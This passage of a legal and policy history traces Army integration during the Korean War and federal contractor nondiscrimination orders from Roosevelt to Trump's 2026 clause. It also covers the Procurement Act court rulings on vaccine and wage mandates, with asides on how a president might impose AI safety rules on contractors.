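The Army doubled in size in the first five months of the Korean War. With no quota limiting Black enlistment, the Black share of first-time enlistments rose from 8.2 percent in March 1950 to 25.2 percent in August. The Army sent most of these recruits to existing Black units, and by April 1951 some of those units were as much as 60 percent over their authorized strength. Meanwhile, white units in Korea were losing men faster than the Army could replace them.

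Commanders in Korea assigned Black replacements wherever they needed men, as MacGregor describes in *The Army Integrates*. In August 1950 the commander of the 9th Infantry Regiment sent two Black officers and 89 enlisted men to his two white battalions, which were badly short of troops. By December Black soldiers made up about 11 percent of the regiment, and a Black officer commanded one of its companies. By May 1951 about 61 percent of the infantry companies in the Eighth Army, the main American ground force in Korea, were at least partly integrated.

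Training camps at home had a similar problem, because their commanders could not predict how many Black and white draftees would arrive on a given day. A Black training unit might be overcrowded while instructors in a white unit had nobody to teach. The commander of Fort Jackson, South Carolina, called sorting new arrivals by race "ridiculous." In the fall of 1950 the Defense Department turned down Congressman Jacob Javits's request to integrate training at Fort Dix, New Jersey. By March 1951 Fort Dix and the Army's other training divisions had integrated, with no reported racial incidents.

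The 24th Infantry, a Black regiment formed after the Civil War, also influenced opinion on integration. In September 1950 its division commander asked the Eighth Army to remove it from combat, calling it untrustworthy and prone to panic. He blamed the regiment as an organization and wanted to distribute its soldiers among other units. The NAACP sent the lawyer Thurgood Marshall to investigate the many courts-martial of the regiment's soldiers. He concluded that they had not received fair trials and blamed segregation. The Army's investigators and Marshall disagreed about much else, but both saw integration as the remedy.

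On May 14, 1951, General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded American forces in the Far East, asked for permission to end segregation there. The Army approved his plan on July 1 and announced it on July 26, the third anniversary of Truman's order. The Army dissolved the 24th Infantry on October 1. By the end of October the Eighth Army had integrated about three-quarters of its infantry units, and it finished integrating the rest of its units in May 1952.

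### Project Clear

In March 1951, Army headquarters asked the Operations Research Office, a contractor attached to Johns Hopkins University, to study how best to use Black soldiers. The study, code-named Project Clear, combined existing Army data with a battlefield survey by social scientists. A separate team from the Army's personnel staff interviewed combat commanders in Korea and found that they "almost unanimously favor integration."

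The Project Clear researchers found that large Black units were less reliable on average than large white ones, but that individual Black soldiers in integrated units performed about as well as white soldiers. Integration raised Black morale and did not lower white morale. White soldiers usually viewed integration more favorably after experiencing it. White officers in charge of Black units tended to attribute the units' problems to race, while those who led mixed units saw theirs as ordinary military problems. The researchers concluded that segregation made the Army less effective.

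The study was not a controlled experiment. Commanders in Korea had integrated units in response to casualties and the need for replacements, so mixed and segregated units may have differed in other ways, such as leadership or training. But the study's conclusions closely matched those of the Army's 1945 surveys in Europe, which makes it less likely that they reflected something peculiar to Korea.

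The Army had approved Ridgway's plan to integrate the Far East three weeks before Collins heard Project Clear's preliminary findings on July 23, so the study did not cause that decision. It had more influence on the Army's next steps. The final report recommended integrating the Army worldwide, and the researchers found that local civilians would accept integration on military posts as a military matter. On December 29, 1951, Collins ordered all major commanders to prepare plans for integration. The Army kept the full study from the public for more than a decade.

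### How quickly units integrated

Most commanders in Europe were skeptical of integration, and many did not know how well it had gone in Korea. They began integrating in April 1952 on Collins's instructions, and later praised the program as one of their main achievements. Early in 1952, a Pentagon official told Senator Richard Russell, who had tried to write segregation into the 1948 draft law, that the Army was going to integrate. Russell answered that he would not help, "but I won't hinder him either."

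The available figures, which come from MacGregor and, for the Air Force, the Fahy Committee, do not all count the same groups.

| Date | Group | Share in integrated units |
|---|---|---|
| January 1950 | Black Air Force personnel | About 74 percent, including those in training |
| Spring 1951 | Black soldiers in the Far East | About 19 percent, half of them in mostly Black units |
| April 1951 | Black soldiers, whole Army | 2 percent |
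| End of 1951 | Black enlisted soldiers in Europe | About 7 percent |
| October 1953 | Black soldiers, whole Army | 95 percent |

The Army-wide figure of 2 percent for April 1951 looks too low if nearly a fifth of the Black soldiers in the Far East were in mixed units and the training divisions had integrated. It may exclude trainees and unofficial transfers. Even with a generous correction, a large majority of Black soldiers were still in segregated units almost three years after Truman's order.

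The Army inactivated its last major all-Black unit, the 94th Engineer Battalion in Europe, in November 1954. The Secretary of Defense had announced the end of all segregated units several weeks earlier.

### Whether the war or the order integrated the Army

MacGregor writes that integration of the Army "was not accomplished by executive fiat." He credits Army leaders' eventual acceptance that integrated units fought better, as the committee had argued and troops in Korea demonstrated. Darden (1993), in *The Integration of Afro-Americans into the Army Mainstream (1948-1954)*, a thesis for the Army's staff college, reached the slightly different conclusion that the order started integration but did not achieve it by itself, and that the war then accelerated it.

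The timing suggests that the Korean War did more than the order to integrate the Army. The Army did little in the two years after the order, then integrated most of its infantry in Korea in about fifteen months. The commanders who began mixing units there were trying to replace casualties, while Army headquarters was still debating whether to restore its quota on Black enlistment.

However, a shortage of infantry had also led the Army to put Black and white soldiers in the same companies in Europe in 1945, and it went back to segregation after the war. A shortage alone was not enough to produce lasting change. In 1950 the Army had a presidential policy against unequal treatment and a regulation that allowed Black soldiers to serve in white units, and it no longer had a quota on Black enlistment. All three changes came from the 1948 order and the committee it created.

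The end of the quota probably mattered most. Under the 10 percent limit, the Army could have turned away Black volunteers and kept its Black units at a manageable size, as it had in 1949. Once the quota ended, the Army had thousands of Black soldiers and no room for them in its segregated units. In MacGregor's view, the Army could not keep separate units going once it could no longer cap Black enlistment. The war forced the Army to integrate quickly, but the committee had already taken away the Army's main means of avoiding integration.

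The order made less difference in the other services. The Navy and the Air Force accepted that integration improved efficiency before the committee began to argue for it, according to MacGregor's *Integration in the Air Force and the Navy*. The Marine Corps, like the Army, finished integrating under the pressure of combat.

### The policy after 1954

The Army still limited the proportion of Black soldiers in individual units. Ridgway had integrated units in the Far East with a ceiling of 10 percent, later 12, in combat infantry units, and commanders in Europe used similar limits. MacGregor regards these as the old quota in another form. The services gave up racial quotas in the 1960s.

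National Guard units under state control remained outside the Army's integration program. In 1948 Royall had allowed New Jersey to integrate its Guard because the state's new constitution prohibited segregation, and he was willing to do the same for other states that passed such laws. He would not accept a governor's order instead, because the next governor could reverse it. Congress held hearings in 1949 and 1951 on bills to ban segregation in the Guard, and the issue was still unsettled in the early 1960s.

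Truman's order did nothing about the segregated housing, schools and businesses that Black servicemen and their families faced off base. On July 26, 1963, exactly fifteen years after Truman signed the order, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara issued a directive that made commanders responsible for opposing discrimination against their personnel both on base and in nearby communities. Commanders could declare discriminatory businesses off-limits to their troops if the secretary of their service approved.

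Congress did not write Truman's policy into law while the services were carrying it out, but in 1950 it repealed the old requirement for separate Black regiments, which made it easier for the Army to dissolve the 24th Infantry. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment, but federal appeals courts have held that its employment provisions do not cover uniformed personnel. Equal treatment in the services has therefore depended heavily on the Pentagon's own rules. Haley (2023) notes in *Truman's Executive Order 9981* that the military departments had maintained such policies for 75 years.

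A Supreme Court ruling also made the policy harder to reverse. In May 1954, the Court held in *Bolling v. Sharpe* that the Constitution barred the federal government from segregating public schools in Washington, D.C. A later president could still have withdrawn Truman's order, but would have had great difficulty defending a return to segregated units in court.

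## Nondiscrimination rules for federal contractors, 1941 to 2025

Truman's 1948 order covered people who worked for the government. In 1941, when Congress would not pass a fair employment law, Franklin Roosevelt had used an executive order to restrict how private companies hired. Later presidents rebuilt and extended Roosevelt's order, and a version of it lasted until January 2025.

Orders for military goods were pulling the United States out of the Depression in 1940, but few of the new jobs went to Black workers. Between April and October of that year, unemployment fell from 18 to 13 percent among white Americans but stayed at 22 percent among Black Americans. The US Employment Service found in 1941 that employers had closed 51 percent of defense jobs to Black workers. The president of North American Aviation said it was against company policy to hire them as aircraft workers, whatever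 their training.

A. Philip Randolph, who later led the campaign against a segregated draft, announced a march on Washington for July 1, 1941. He first planned on 10,000 marchers, then raised the figure to 100,000. He met Roosevelt on June 18 and asked for an executive order. Roosevelt refused, saying every other group would then want one too. Randolph would not call off the march without an order, and on June 25 Roosevelt signed Executive Order 8802.

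The order declared that employers and unions in defense industries had a duty not to discriminate by race, creed, color or national origin. Roosevelt cited the Constitution and "the statutes" without naming one, as Truman would in 1948. The declared duty had little legal force by itself. The order was on firmer legal ground in requiring the government's own purchasing officers to put a nondiscrimination clause in every new defense contract. Randolph had also wanted the armed forces integrated, but Roosevelt left them segregated.

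### The Fair Employment Practice Committee

Roosevelt created the Fair Employment Practice Committee to hear complaints. It started with a staff of 11 and a budget of $80,000. It could investigate, hold public hearings and recommend remedies, but it could not compel witnesses to appear, fine anyone or cancel a contract. In May 1943 Roosevelt replaced it with an independent committee of the same name and extended the nondiscrimination clause to all government contracts.

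Even government officials disagreed about whether the clause was compulsory. The Comptroller General, who audits federal spending for Congress, concluded in the fall of 1943 that agencies did not have to include it. Roosevelt wrote to his Attorney General that they did. Around the same time, the committee ordered a group of Southern railroads to stop keeping Black workers out of skilled jobs. The railroads openly refused, and the committee could only refer the case to Roosevelt, who appointed another committee to look into it.

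The government did use force once, in Philadelphia. On August 1, 1944, white transit workers went on strike because eight Black employees had begun training to operate trolleys, as the committee had demanded. The strike kept war workers from reaching their plants. Roosevelt had the Army take over the transit system and sent about 5,000 troops. The strikers returned within a week. But his power to seize the system came from the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, a wartime statute on strikes, and the nondiscrimination order alone would not have supported the seizure.

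Black workers held less than 3 percent of jobs in war industries in early 1942 and about 8 percent by late 1944. Employers were also short of labor by then, so the committee was not responsible for the whole increase. The economist William Collins, in *Race, Roosevelt, and Wartime Production* (2001), concluded that the committee helped Black workers get into war industries. It had much less success in the South.

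Opponents in Congress tried to cut off the committee's funding. In 1944 Richard Russell, the Georgia senator who later tried to write segregation into the draft law, won an amendment to a spending bill. Under the Russell Amendment, an agency created by executive order could not spend federal funds after its first year unless Congress had specifically approved the spending. Congress funded the committee for one more year. In July 1945 it appropriated a final sum to close the committee, and the staff left in 1946.

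Supporters of the Fair Employment Practice Committee tried to replace it with a permanent commission created by statute. In February 1946 a majority of voting senators supported ending a Southern filibuster against the bill, but the 48 to 36 vote fell well short of the two-thirds needed, and the committee closed.

The Russell Amendment is still in the US Code, so a president who set up an AI oversight office by executive order would probably need Congress to fund it after a year, or would have to give the work to an agency that already had a budget.

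### Rebuilding the rule, 1951 to 1965

On December 3, 1951, Truman signed Executive Order 10308, which created a committee to improve compliance with the nondiscrimination clause in federal contracts. He drew some of its members from the purchasing agencies and had those agencies pay its costs under a 1945 law on interagency groups. The chairman was Dwight Palmer, the cable manufacturer who had served on the Fahy Committee.

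Palmer's committee had no power to punish contractors. It reported in January 1953 that the nondiscrimination clause was "almost forgotten, dead and buried" in the standard language of government contracts. Contracting officers rarely raised it with companies, and many companies did not know what it required. In August, President Dwight Eisenhower replaced Palmer's committee with one under Vice President Richard Nixon, which relied mainly on persuasion.

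President John F. Kennedy's Executive Order 10925, signed on March 6, 1961, required contractors to take "affirmative action" to ensure that they treated applicants and employees without regard to race. Until then, a company could comply by not discriminating, and the government usually learned of violations only if someone complained. Hobart Taylor Jr. and George Bunn, who revised the draft, chose the phrase "affirmative action" because they thought Eisenhower's approach had been too passive. Contractors had to file compliance reports, and those that broke the rules could lose their contracts and become ineligible for new ones.

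Vice President Lyndon Johnson chaired Kennedy's committee. Senator Lister Hill of Alabama complained that it intruded on private business. Civil rights groups worried that it demanded too little of companies, because it also ran a voluntary program called Plans for Progress, in which large companies promised to improve their own hiring. The Southern Regional Council, a civil rights research group, checked on 24 signers with operations in Atlanta and found evidence in 1963 that only seven were keeping their promises.

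Congress banned employment discrimination by most larger employers in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but President Johnson kept the contractor program. His Executive Order 11246 of September 24, 1965, repeated most of Kennedy's requirements and moved enforcement to the Department of Labor, which had a budget from Congress and did not depend on a temporary committee. Although Title VII already prohibited contractors from discriminating, their duty to take affirmative steps came only from the order.

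### From one contract to the whole workforce

Johnson's order reached companies indirectly, through a series of steps, some of which the Labor Department added later by regulation.

1. The President told agencies to put an equal opportunity clause in their contracts. The basic rules applied to companies with more than $10,000 in federal business.

2. By signing, a company promised not to discriminate against "any employee or applicant for employment." The promise was not limited to people who worked on the government's order. If an aircraft maker sold a few planes to the Air Force, the clause also protected workers on its civilian assembly lines. The Labor Department could exempt a facility that had nothing to do with the contract, but otherwise the clause covered the whole company.

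3. The contractor had to put the same clause in its subcontracts and purchase orders, so the rule also reached firms that had never dealt with the government.

4. A contractor with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more had to write an affirmative action plan. It counted its workers by job group and compared them with the qualified people available. Where it employed fewer women or minority workers than that comparison suggested, it set goals for improvement.

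5. Federal officials could inspect the company's records and audit its plan. The purchasing agencies did most of this work until 1978, when President Jimmy Carter consolidated it in the Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs.

6. If auditors found a violation, they first tried to negotiate a settlement, which might include back pay. A company that refused could lose its contracts and, after a hearing, its eligibility for future ones.

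The government rarely barred a company from contracting, since most firms preferred to settle. The Labor Department estimated that contractors employed about a fifth of the American workforce.

The second step matters most for AI because a president who wanted to regulate how developers train and test their models would have to cover work that no federal contract pays for. Johnson's clause covered such work, and companies accepted it for decades. In 1981, however, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit refused to let the Labor Department apply the order to Liberty Mutual, which sold workers' compensation insurance to contractors but had no federal contract of its own. The judges found that the connection between the insurer's hiring and the cost of what the government bought was too weak.

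### The Philadelphia Plan

Construction was harder to change because contractors usually hired through union halls, and several skilled unions had almost no Black members. A builder could promise equal treatment and still end up with an all-white crew.

In June 1969 the Labor Department under President Richard Nixon issued the Philadelphia Plan. It covered six trades, including ironworkers, plumbers and electricians, on federally assisted projects costing more than $500,000 in the five-county Philadelphia area. For each trade, the department set a range for minority employment that rose every year. The range for ironworkers started at 5 to 9 percent in 1970 and reached 22 to 26 percent in 1973. A company had to commit to a target within the range before it could win a contract. If it missed the target, it could avoid penalties by showing a good-faith effort.

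The Comptroller General decided that the plan imposed racial quotas and violated Title VII, but the Attorney General disagreed. In December 1969 the Senate attached a provision to a spending bill that would have let the Comptroller General's view prevail. Nixon lobbied against the provision, the House rejected it 208 to 156, and the Senate then dropped it. Congress had considered stopping the plan and decided not to, but it had not voted to approve it.

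A group of contractors sued, arguing in part that the President had no authority to make such a rule. They lost in the district court in 1970 and in the Third Circuit in April 1971, in *Contractors Association of Eastern Pennsylvania v. Secretary of Labor*.

Judge John Gibbons started from Justice Jackson's three categories in the steel seizure case. For goods and services the government buys itself, he placed nondiscrimination clauses in the strongest category, where the President acts with Congress's express or implied authorization. Congress had given the executive broad authority over purchasing, and presidents since Roosevelt had used it to require such clauses. Gibbons also reasoned that suppliers who exclude qualified workers because of their race draw on a smaller pool of labor, so over time the government may pay more and wait longer.

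The Philadelphia projects raised a further problem because states and other bodies were building them with federal aid. Gibbons reasoned that when Congress funds a program and leaves the details to the executive, it also lets the President protect the federal interest in the work. The government wanted the largest possible supply of skilled labor for projects it helped fund, as it did for its own.

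The contractors pointed out that Title VII, by its own terms, does not require employers to give preferential treatment to correct a racial imbalance. Gibbons answered that this provision limits only what Title VII itself requires, not the President's separate program. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Congress came close to endorsing the program in 1972, when it amended Title VII. It rejected proposals to curb the order and guaranteed some contractors a hearing before the government could cut off their contracts. That made the program look more secure, but the Supreme Court never settled where the program's authority came from. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Court called the origins of Congress's authorization "somewhat obscure" and decided the case on other grounds.

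A president who issued an AI rule for contractors could rely on part of Gibbons's reasoning. The argument would be strongest for a rule that made the government's own AI purchases safer or more reliable, and weaker for one meant mainly to protect the public from models the government never buys. Courts have since developed Gibbons's practical link into the nexus test, under which they examine how closely a rule serves economy and efficiency in federal purchasing. The president would also lack the long history Gibbons relied on, since by 1971 contractors had been signing nondiscrimination clauses for thirty years.

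### Whether the rule changed hiring

Researchers can study the order's effects because large employers file yearly counts of their workers by race, sex and type of job, and state whether they are federal contractors. The effects are hard to isolate because contractors differ from other companies in ways that may also affect hiring. For instance, they tend to be larger, and they choose to seek government work.

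In *The Impact of Affirmative Action on Employment* (1984), the economist Jonathan Leonard compared contractors with other employers, following more than 68,000 workplaces with about 16 million employees from 1974 to 1980. After adjusting for differences such as industry, region and size, he found that Black men's and women's share of jobs grew faster at contractors. In a companion study, he found that companies with higher hiring goals hired more minority workers, but companies usually fell well short of their goals, so they were evidently not treating them as strict quotas.

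In a 1990 review, Leonard reported a different pattern after the Reagan administration relaxed enforcement. Between 1980 and 1984, Black employment grew more slowly at contractors than at other companies. The order's requirements had not changed, which suggests that contractors had been responding more to the likelihood of an audit than to the clause they had signed.

In *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women* (2016), Fidan Kurtulus used reports from more than 100,000 firms between 1973 and 2003 to examine how each firm's workforce changed when its contractor status changed. This method controls for differences between firms that stay constant over time. Black and Native American workers, both men and women, benefited most.

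Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) gives the clearest estimate of the order's effect. Miller tracked workplaces from 1978 to 2004, before and after they first became subject to the order. After five years, the order had raised the Black share of their employees by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing at a similar pace after a workplace stopped being a contractor. Miller thinks this is because some employers had invested in better ways of screening applicants and had no reason to give them up.

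A gain of 0.8 percentage points is small for one workplace, but the program covered millions of jobs. Miller's results are also hard to reconcile with Leonard's finding that contractors lost their lead in the early 1980s, though the two studies compare different groups of employers over different periods. Neither study can fully rule out that companies sought federal contracts when they were about to change their hiring anyway.

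### Revocation in 2025

On January 21, 2025, the day after he returned to office, President Trump revoked Johnson's order with Executive Order 14173, *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity* (2025). The new order allowed contractors to keep following the old rules for 90 days. Trump also told the Labor Department's compliance office to immediately stop holding contractors responsible for affirmative action. He ended the program without a vote in Congress, after more than 59 years under eleven presidents.

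Trump then used contracts to pursue nearly the opposite policy. He told agencies to include in every contract and grant two terms aimed at diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. The recipient must certify that it does not operate "any programs promoting DEI" that violate federal antidiscrimination laws, and must agree that its compliance with those laws is material to the government's decision to pay it.

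Under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, a false statement is "material" if it was important enough to affect payment. The government normally has to prove this, but a contractor who signs the certification concedes much of the point in advance. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's losses plus penalties, and private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. Trump's certification relies mainly on the fear of such a lawsuit, whereas Johnson's program relied on audits and negotiation.

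### The court fight over the certification

Diversity officers, university professors and the city of Baltimore sued in Maryland, arguing that the certification violated their freedom of speech. On February 21, 2025, Judge Adam Abelson blocked it nationwide. His ruling did not affect the revocation of Johnson's order, as Littler's *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration's Broad Attack on DEI* noted. The Fourth Circuit suspended the injunction three weeks later.

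On February 6, 2026, the Fourth Circuit threw out the injunction. According to Ropes & Gray's *Fourth Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Executive Order Requiring Antidiscrimination* (2026), the judges agreed that the plaintiffs could sue because they faced a "lose-lose-lose" choice: change their programs, sign the certification and risk a False Claims Act case, or give up federal money. But the judges thought the plaintiffs were unlikely to win, because the certification, read literally, covers only programs that already violate the law, and the First Amendment does not protect illegal conduct.

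The court left room for challenges to particular uses of the certification. Chief Judge Albert Diaz wrote separately that the evidence suggested "a more sinister story," in which officials had ended valuable programs because of keywords. Ropes & Gray pointed out that a recipient that waits for a specific case may have to defend its programs during a high-risk fraud suit. The plaintiffs dropped their case on June 26, 2026. They cited the government's assurances on appeal that the certification did not expand existing law, as HR Law Watch reported in *Two Recent Court Decisions Shape the Trump Administration's DEI Executive Orders* (2026).

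The nonprofit Chicago Women in Trades had more success in Illinois. In April 2025 Judge Matthew Kennelly barred the Labor Department from enforcing the certification and extended the protection beyond the plaintiff. The Supreme Court cautioned against such broad injunctions that June, but Kennelly declined to narrow his, according to JD Supra's *Illinois Federal Court Upholds Nationwide Injunction*. The Seventh Circuit heard the government's appeal on January 30, 2026, and its judges pressed the Justice Department to define "illegal" DEI.

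### The 2026 contractor clause

Trump added a more detailed rule on March 26, 2026, in Executive Order 14398, *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (2026). He named the Procurement Act as his authority, which he had not done in 2025. He also argued that DEI programs raise contractors' costs, which they pass on to the government.

The order's clause forbids "racially discriminatory DEI activities," defined as treating people differently by race or ethnicity in areas such as hiring, contracting and training. Many of its enforcement terms come from Johnson's order. Contractors must open their records to the government and include the clause in subcontracts, and violators can lose their contracts and their eligibility for new ones. Contractors must also report subcontractors' violations that they know about or reasonably should know about.

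David Goldstein, a lawyer at the firm Littler, compared the two systems in *Executive Order 11246 Redux*. Trump's clause doesn't cover sex discrimination, and each agency enforces it separately, so requirements may vary. Goldstein thought the clause prohibited only what was already illegal, but warned that the President's open hostility to DEI might make contractors reluctant to run even lawful programs.

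The clause is also worded more narrowly than Johnson's. It begins "In connection with the performance of work under this contract," whereas Johnson's protected any employee or applicant. Judge Abelson, who had blocked the 2025 certification, declined to block the new order on October 14, 2026. The plaintiffs' lawyers said he had confirmed that it applied only to work on the specific contract, according to *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors* (Wiessner, 2026). Abelson found that the new clause bars only intentional discrimination that federal law already prohibits.

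Recipients of federal grants have done better in court than contractors. On June 29, 2026, a judge in Seattle blocked DEI conditions on grants to a group of cities and counties. HR Law Watch reported that the agencies had not identified any statute authorizing the conditions across so many programs. According to the law firm Ogletree, another judge, in Rhode Island, struck down similar conditions because the agencies had given little reason for them beyond the President's orders. A president can cite the Procurement Act for conditions on contracts, but the act does not cover grants in the same way.

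Nineteen states and Washington, D.C., sued in June 2026 over how agencies had put the March order into effect, trying to apply the procedural argument to contracts. The council that writes federal purchasing rules had not asked for public comment before it told agencies on April 17 to start using the clause. The states contend that they could have warned officials about the clause's problems if the council had followed the required steps. The administration asked the court in September to dismiss the case, which was still pending in mid-October.

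## Vaccine and wage rules for contractors, and the limits courts set

Congress passed the Procurement Act after World War II exposed widespread disorder in federal purchasing, according to *Ninth Circuit Review-Reviewed*, a post on the law blog Notice & Comment. Trump cited the act for his March 2026 contractor order.

The act's purpose, under Section 101, is to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying property and services. Section 121(a) lets the President "prescribe policies and directives that the President considers necessary to carry out this subtitle," meaning the part of the US Code that contains both sections. The policies and directives must be consistent with the subtitle.

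Judges disagree about whether a president can "carry out" the act's statement of purpose itself. Under the broader reading, a president can demand almost anything of contractors that might plausibly make federal purchasing cheaper or better. Under the narrower reading, the president has to rely on a more specific provision of the act, and most of those govern how agencies buy, not how contractors run their businesses. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *Federal Contractors Face New Compliance Risks, Litigation Possibilities Under DEI Executive Order* (2026).

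### The nexus test

In November 1978 President Jimmy Carter tried to slow inflation by asking companies to limit raises and price increases. The limits were voluntary, but under Carter's Executive Order 12092, a company that exceeded them could not win a government contract worth more than $5 million. The AFL-CIO, the country's main federation of unions, sued Alfred Kahn, who chaired the council that set the limits.

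GAO, Congress's audit office, thought the order had no legal force. It reasoned that a company dependent on government business had to comply, get a waiver or close, so its compliance "can hardly be labeled voluntary."

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the order in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979), nine days after hearing the case. The judges read "economy" and "efficiency" broadly, to include the price, quality, suitability and availability of what the government buys. They reasoned that the government would probably pay less if contractors held down their wages and prices. They also held that nobody has a right to a government contract, so refusing one was different from imposing mandatory controls.

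The nexus test comes from *AFL-CIO v. Kahn*, which held that a contractor rule is valid if it has a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency in federal purchasing. A dissenting judge wrote that Carter's order carried out a presidential policy instead of a congressional one, and that Carter had drafted it like a statute. Justice Black had objected to Truman's steel seizure on the same grounds. The majority answered that Carter, unlike Truman, had statutory authority.

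The D.C. Circuit has since applied the test leniently. In 2003 it upheld an order by President George W. Bush that made contractors post notices telling workers they did not have to join a union. The judges accepted that better-informed workers might be more productive. According to a post on Notice & Comment, the court has said an order can survive even if there is "a rather obvious case" that it would raise costs. The post's author, who works for a legal foundation that has challenged contractor rules, calls the standard "impossibly forgiving." But the Fourth Circuit used a similar test in 1981 when it ruled against the government and for the insurer Liberty Mutual.

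### An order that conflicted with labor law

In 1994 a Republican filibuster defeated a bill against permanently replacing striking workers, as *Permanent Replacements, Presidential Power* recounts. President Bill Clinton then pursued the same policy through Executive Order 12954, which barred agencies from contracting with employers that hired permanent replacements during a strike. The Justice Department concluded that the order contradicted no specific provision of the Procurement Act, so the remaining question was whether the order served the act's purposes.

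The D.C. Circuit struck down Clinton's order in 1996 in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*. Judge Laurence Silberman compared the order with the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions and strikes, which lets employers hire permanent replacements for strikers. The judges held that a president could not use federal purchasing to take away that freedom. The government said it was only choosing its suppliers, but the judges thought Clinton was setting labor policy for thousands of companies. When the government asked for a rehearing, they rejected the idea that Congress had let procurement orders override other federal statutes.

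Clinton lost because his order conflicted with a law already in force, not because Congress had failed to pass his bill. An AI rule for contractors would probably face less risk of such a conflict, since no comparable federal statute protects a developer's freedom to train and release models. It could still conflict with narrower laws, such as those requiring open competition for contracts.

### The vaccine mandate

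In September 2021 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14042, which made contractors follow federal guidance on COVID-19 safety. The guidance required their employees to be vaccinated unless they qualified for an exemption. Biden argued that vaccination would reduce absences and labor costs, and so make contractors more efficient. States and business groups sued, and in December a federal judge in Georgia blocked the mandate nationwide.

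The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, also ruled against the mandate. Its judges reasoned that a statement of purpose can help a court interpret powers found elsewhere in a statute but "cannot confer freestanding powers upon the President." In the Eleventh Circuit, Judge Britt Grant agreed that an executive order cannot rest on a statute's policy goals alone. Her court limited the Georgia judge's injunction to the parties that had sued.

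The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear authorization from Congress for actions of vast economic or political significance. The judges worried that the government's argument had no limit, and that a president could use it to make contractors certify that their employees took daily vitamins, lived in smoke-free homes and exercised three times a week.

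Only the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, upheld the mandate. In *Mayes v. Biden*, in April 2023, three judges unanimously held that the mandate was closely enough linked to efficient purchasing and that the major questions doctrine does not apply to presidents. Biden withdrew the order the next month, which left the court nothing to decide. On December 28, in a second *Mayes v. Biden* (2023) opinion, the court vacated (canceled) its ruling, so it no longer binds later courts.

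### The $15 minimum wage

Biden's Executive Order 14026 of April 2021 required contractors to pay at least $15 an hour to people working on or in connection with federal contracts. Adjustments for inflation had raised the minimum to $17.20 by January 2024. President Barack Obama had already set a contractor minimum of $10.10 in 2014, which Trump kept in 2018 while exempting seasonal recreation businesses. Biden removed that exemption.

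The end of the exemption led to the Tenth Circuit case. Duke Bradford and his Colorado outdoor adventure company, which operated under federal permits, sued to avoid paying the new wage. In April 2024, the court refused to block the rule during the lawsuit, finding that the rule advanced economy and efficiency. This was not a final decision on the merits, as the law firm Jackson Lewis pointed out. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on January 13, 2025, without giving a reason, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

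The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result, 2–1, in November 2024. Judge Ryan Nelson (2024), in *State of Nebraska v. Su*, wrote that a president can use section 121 only to carry out the act's working provisions, not its statement of purpose. He compared the act with the Defense Production Act, which also combines a statement of purpose with a power to issue orders that "carry out" the law. Nelson thought those two provisions surely did not let a president impose whatever regulations on industry he considered necessary for national security.

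Nelson then considered three more specific provisions the government had cited. One lets agencies specify their needs when they invite bids and add restrictive conditions "to the extent necessary to satisfy the needs of the executive agency." He found that this did not authorize a nationwide wage floor, because the floor stopped bidders from competing on labor costs. Congress had also passed three other statutes on contractors' wages, all based on local rates rather than a single national figure.

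He added that the wage rule would fail even a test based on efficiency. The Labor Department had estimated that the rule would cost contractors $1.7 billion a year and that the government might pay much of this. The department expected higher productivity and lower turnover to offset some of the cost, but had not estimated those savings in dollars.

The Ninth Circuit also faulted the Labor Department for refusing to consider a lower wage or a gradual increase when it wrote its regulation. The department had refused because Biden's order already set the figure. The judges held that it still had to weigh alternatives under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules. An AI rule that an agency wrote on a president's instructions could fail for the same reason, even if the president had the power to order it.

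Judge Gabriel Sanchez dissented, reasoning that agencies have statutory power to set the terms of their contracts and that the President may direct how they use it.

The Ninth Circuit's approach matters for AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California. A president defending an AI rule there could cite the provision on agency needs. If an agency needs a reliable model, it can plausibly require tests of the model it is buying. It would be much harder to explain why the agency needs conditions on models it will never use.

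Three months after *Nebraska v. Su*, three Fifth Circuit judges unanimously upheld the same wage order. In *Texas v. Trump*, Judge Irma Carrillo Ramirez (2025) reasoned that Congress had expressly listed section 101 as part of "this subtitle," so a president could carry it out like any other section. The act does not divide its provisions into operative and inoperative ones. It also lets the President decide what is necessary, so the judges asked only whether the order was consistent with the act.

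Ramirez found the required link in Biden's claims that better pay improves morale and the quality of work and reduces absenteeism. She declined to judge whether the claims were correct, which she considered a policy question for elected officials. Nelson, by contrast, had been willing to examine the Labor Department's cost estimates. Which approach a court takes could decide an AI case, because the government might have little evidence at first that a safety rule would save it money.

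Trump revoked the wage order on March 14, 2025, and both sides agreed that the appeal was moot. On March 28, less than two months after her opinion, the judges issued a second order in *Texas v. Trump* (2025) vacating both that opinion and the lower court's ruling against the wage order.

| Court and case | Rule | Decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth Circuit, *Kentucky v. Biden* (2022) | Vaccine | Against: a statement of purpose gives no power | Judges were still relying on it in 2024 |
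| Eleventh Circuit, *Georgia v. President* (2022) | Vaccine | Against: policy goals are not enough | Judges were still relying on it in 2024 |
| Fifth Circuit, *Louisiana v. Biden* (2022) | Vaccine | Against: major questions doctrine | Ramirez treated it as binding in 2025 |
| Ninth Circuit, *Mayes v. Biden* (2023) | Vaccine | For: close enough nexus | Vacated December 2023 |
| Tenth Circuit, *Bradford* (2024) | Wage | For, at a preliminary stage: serves economy and efficiency | Supreme Court declined to hear it |
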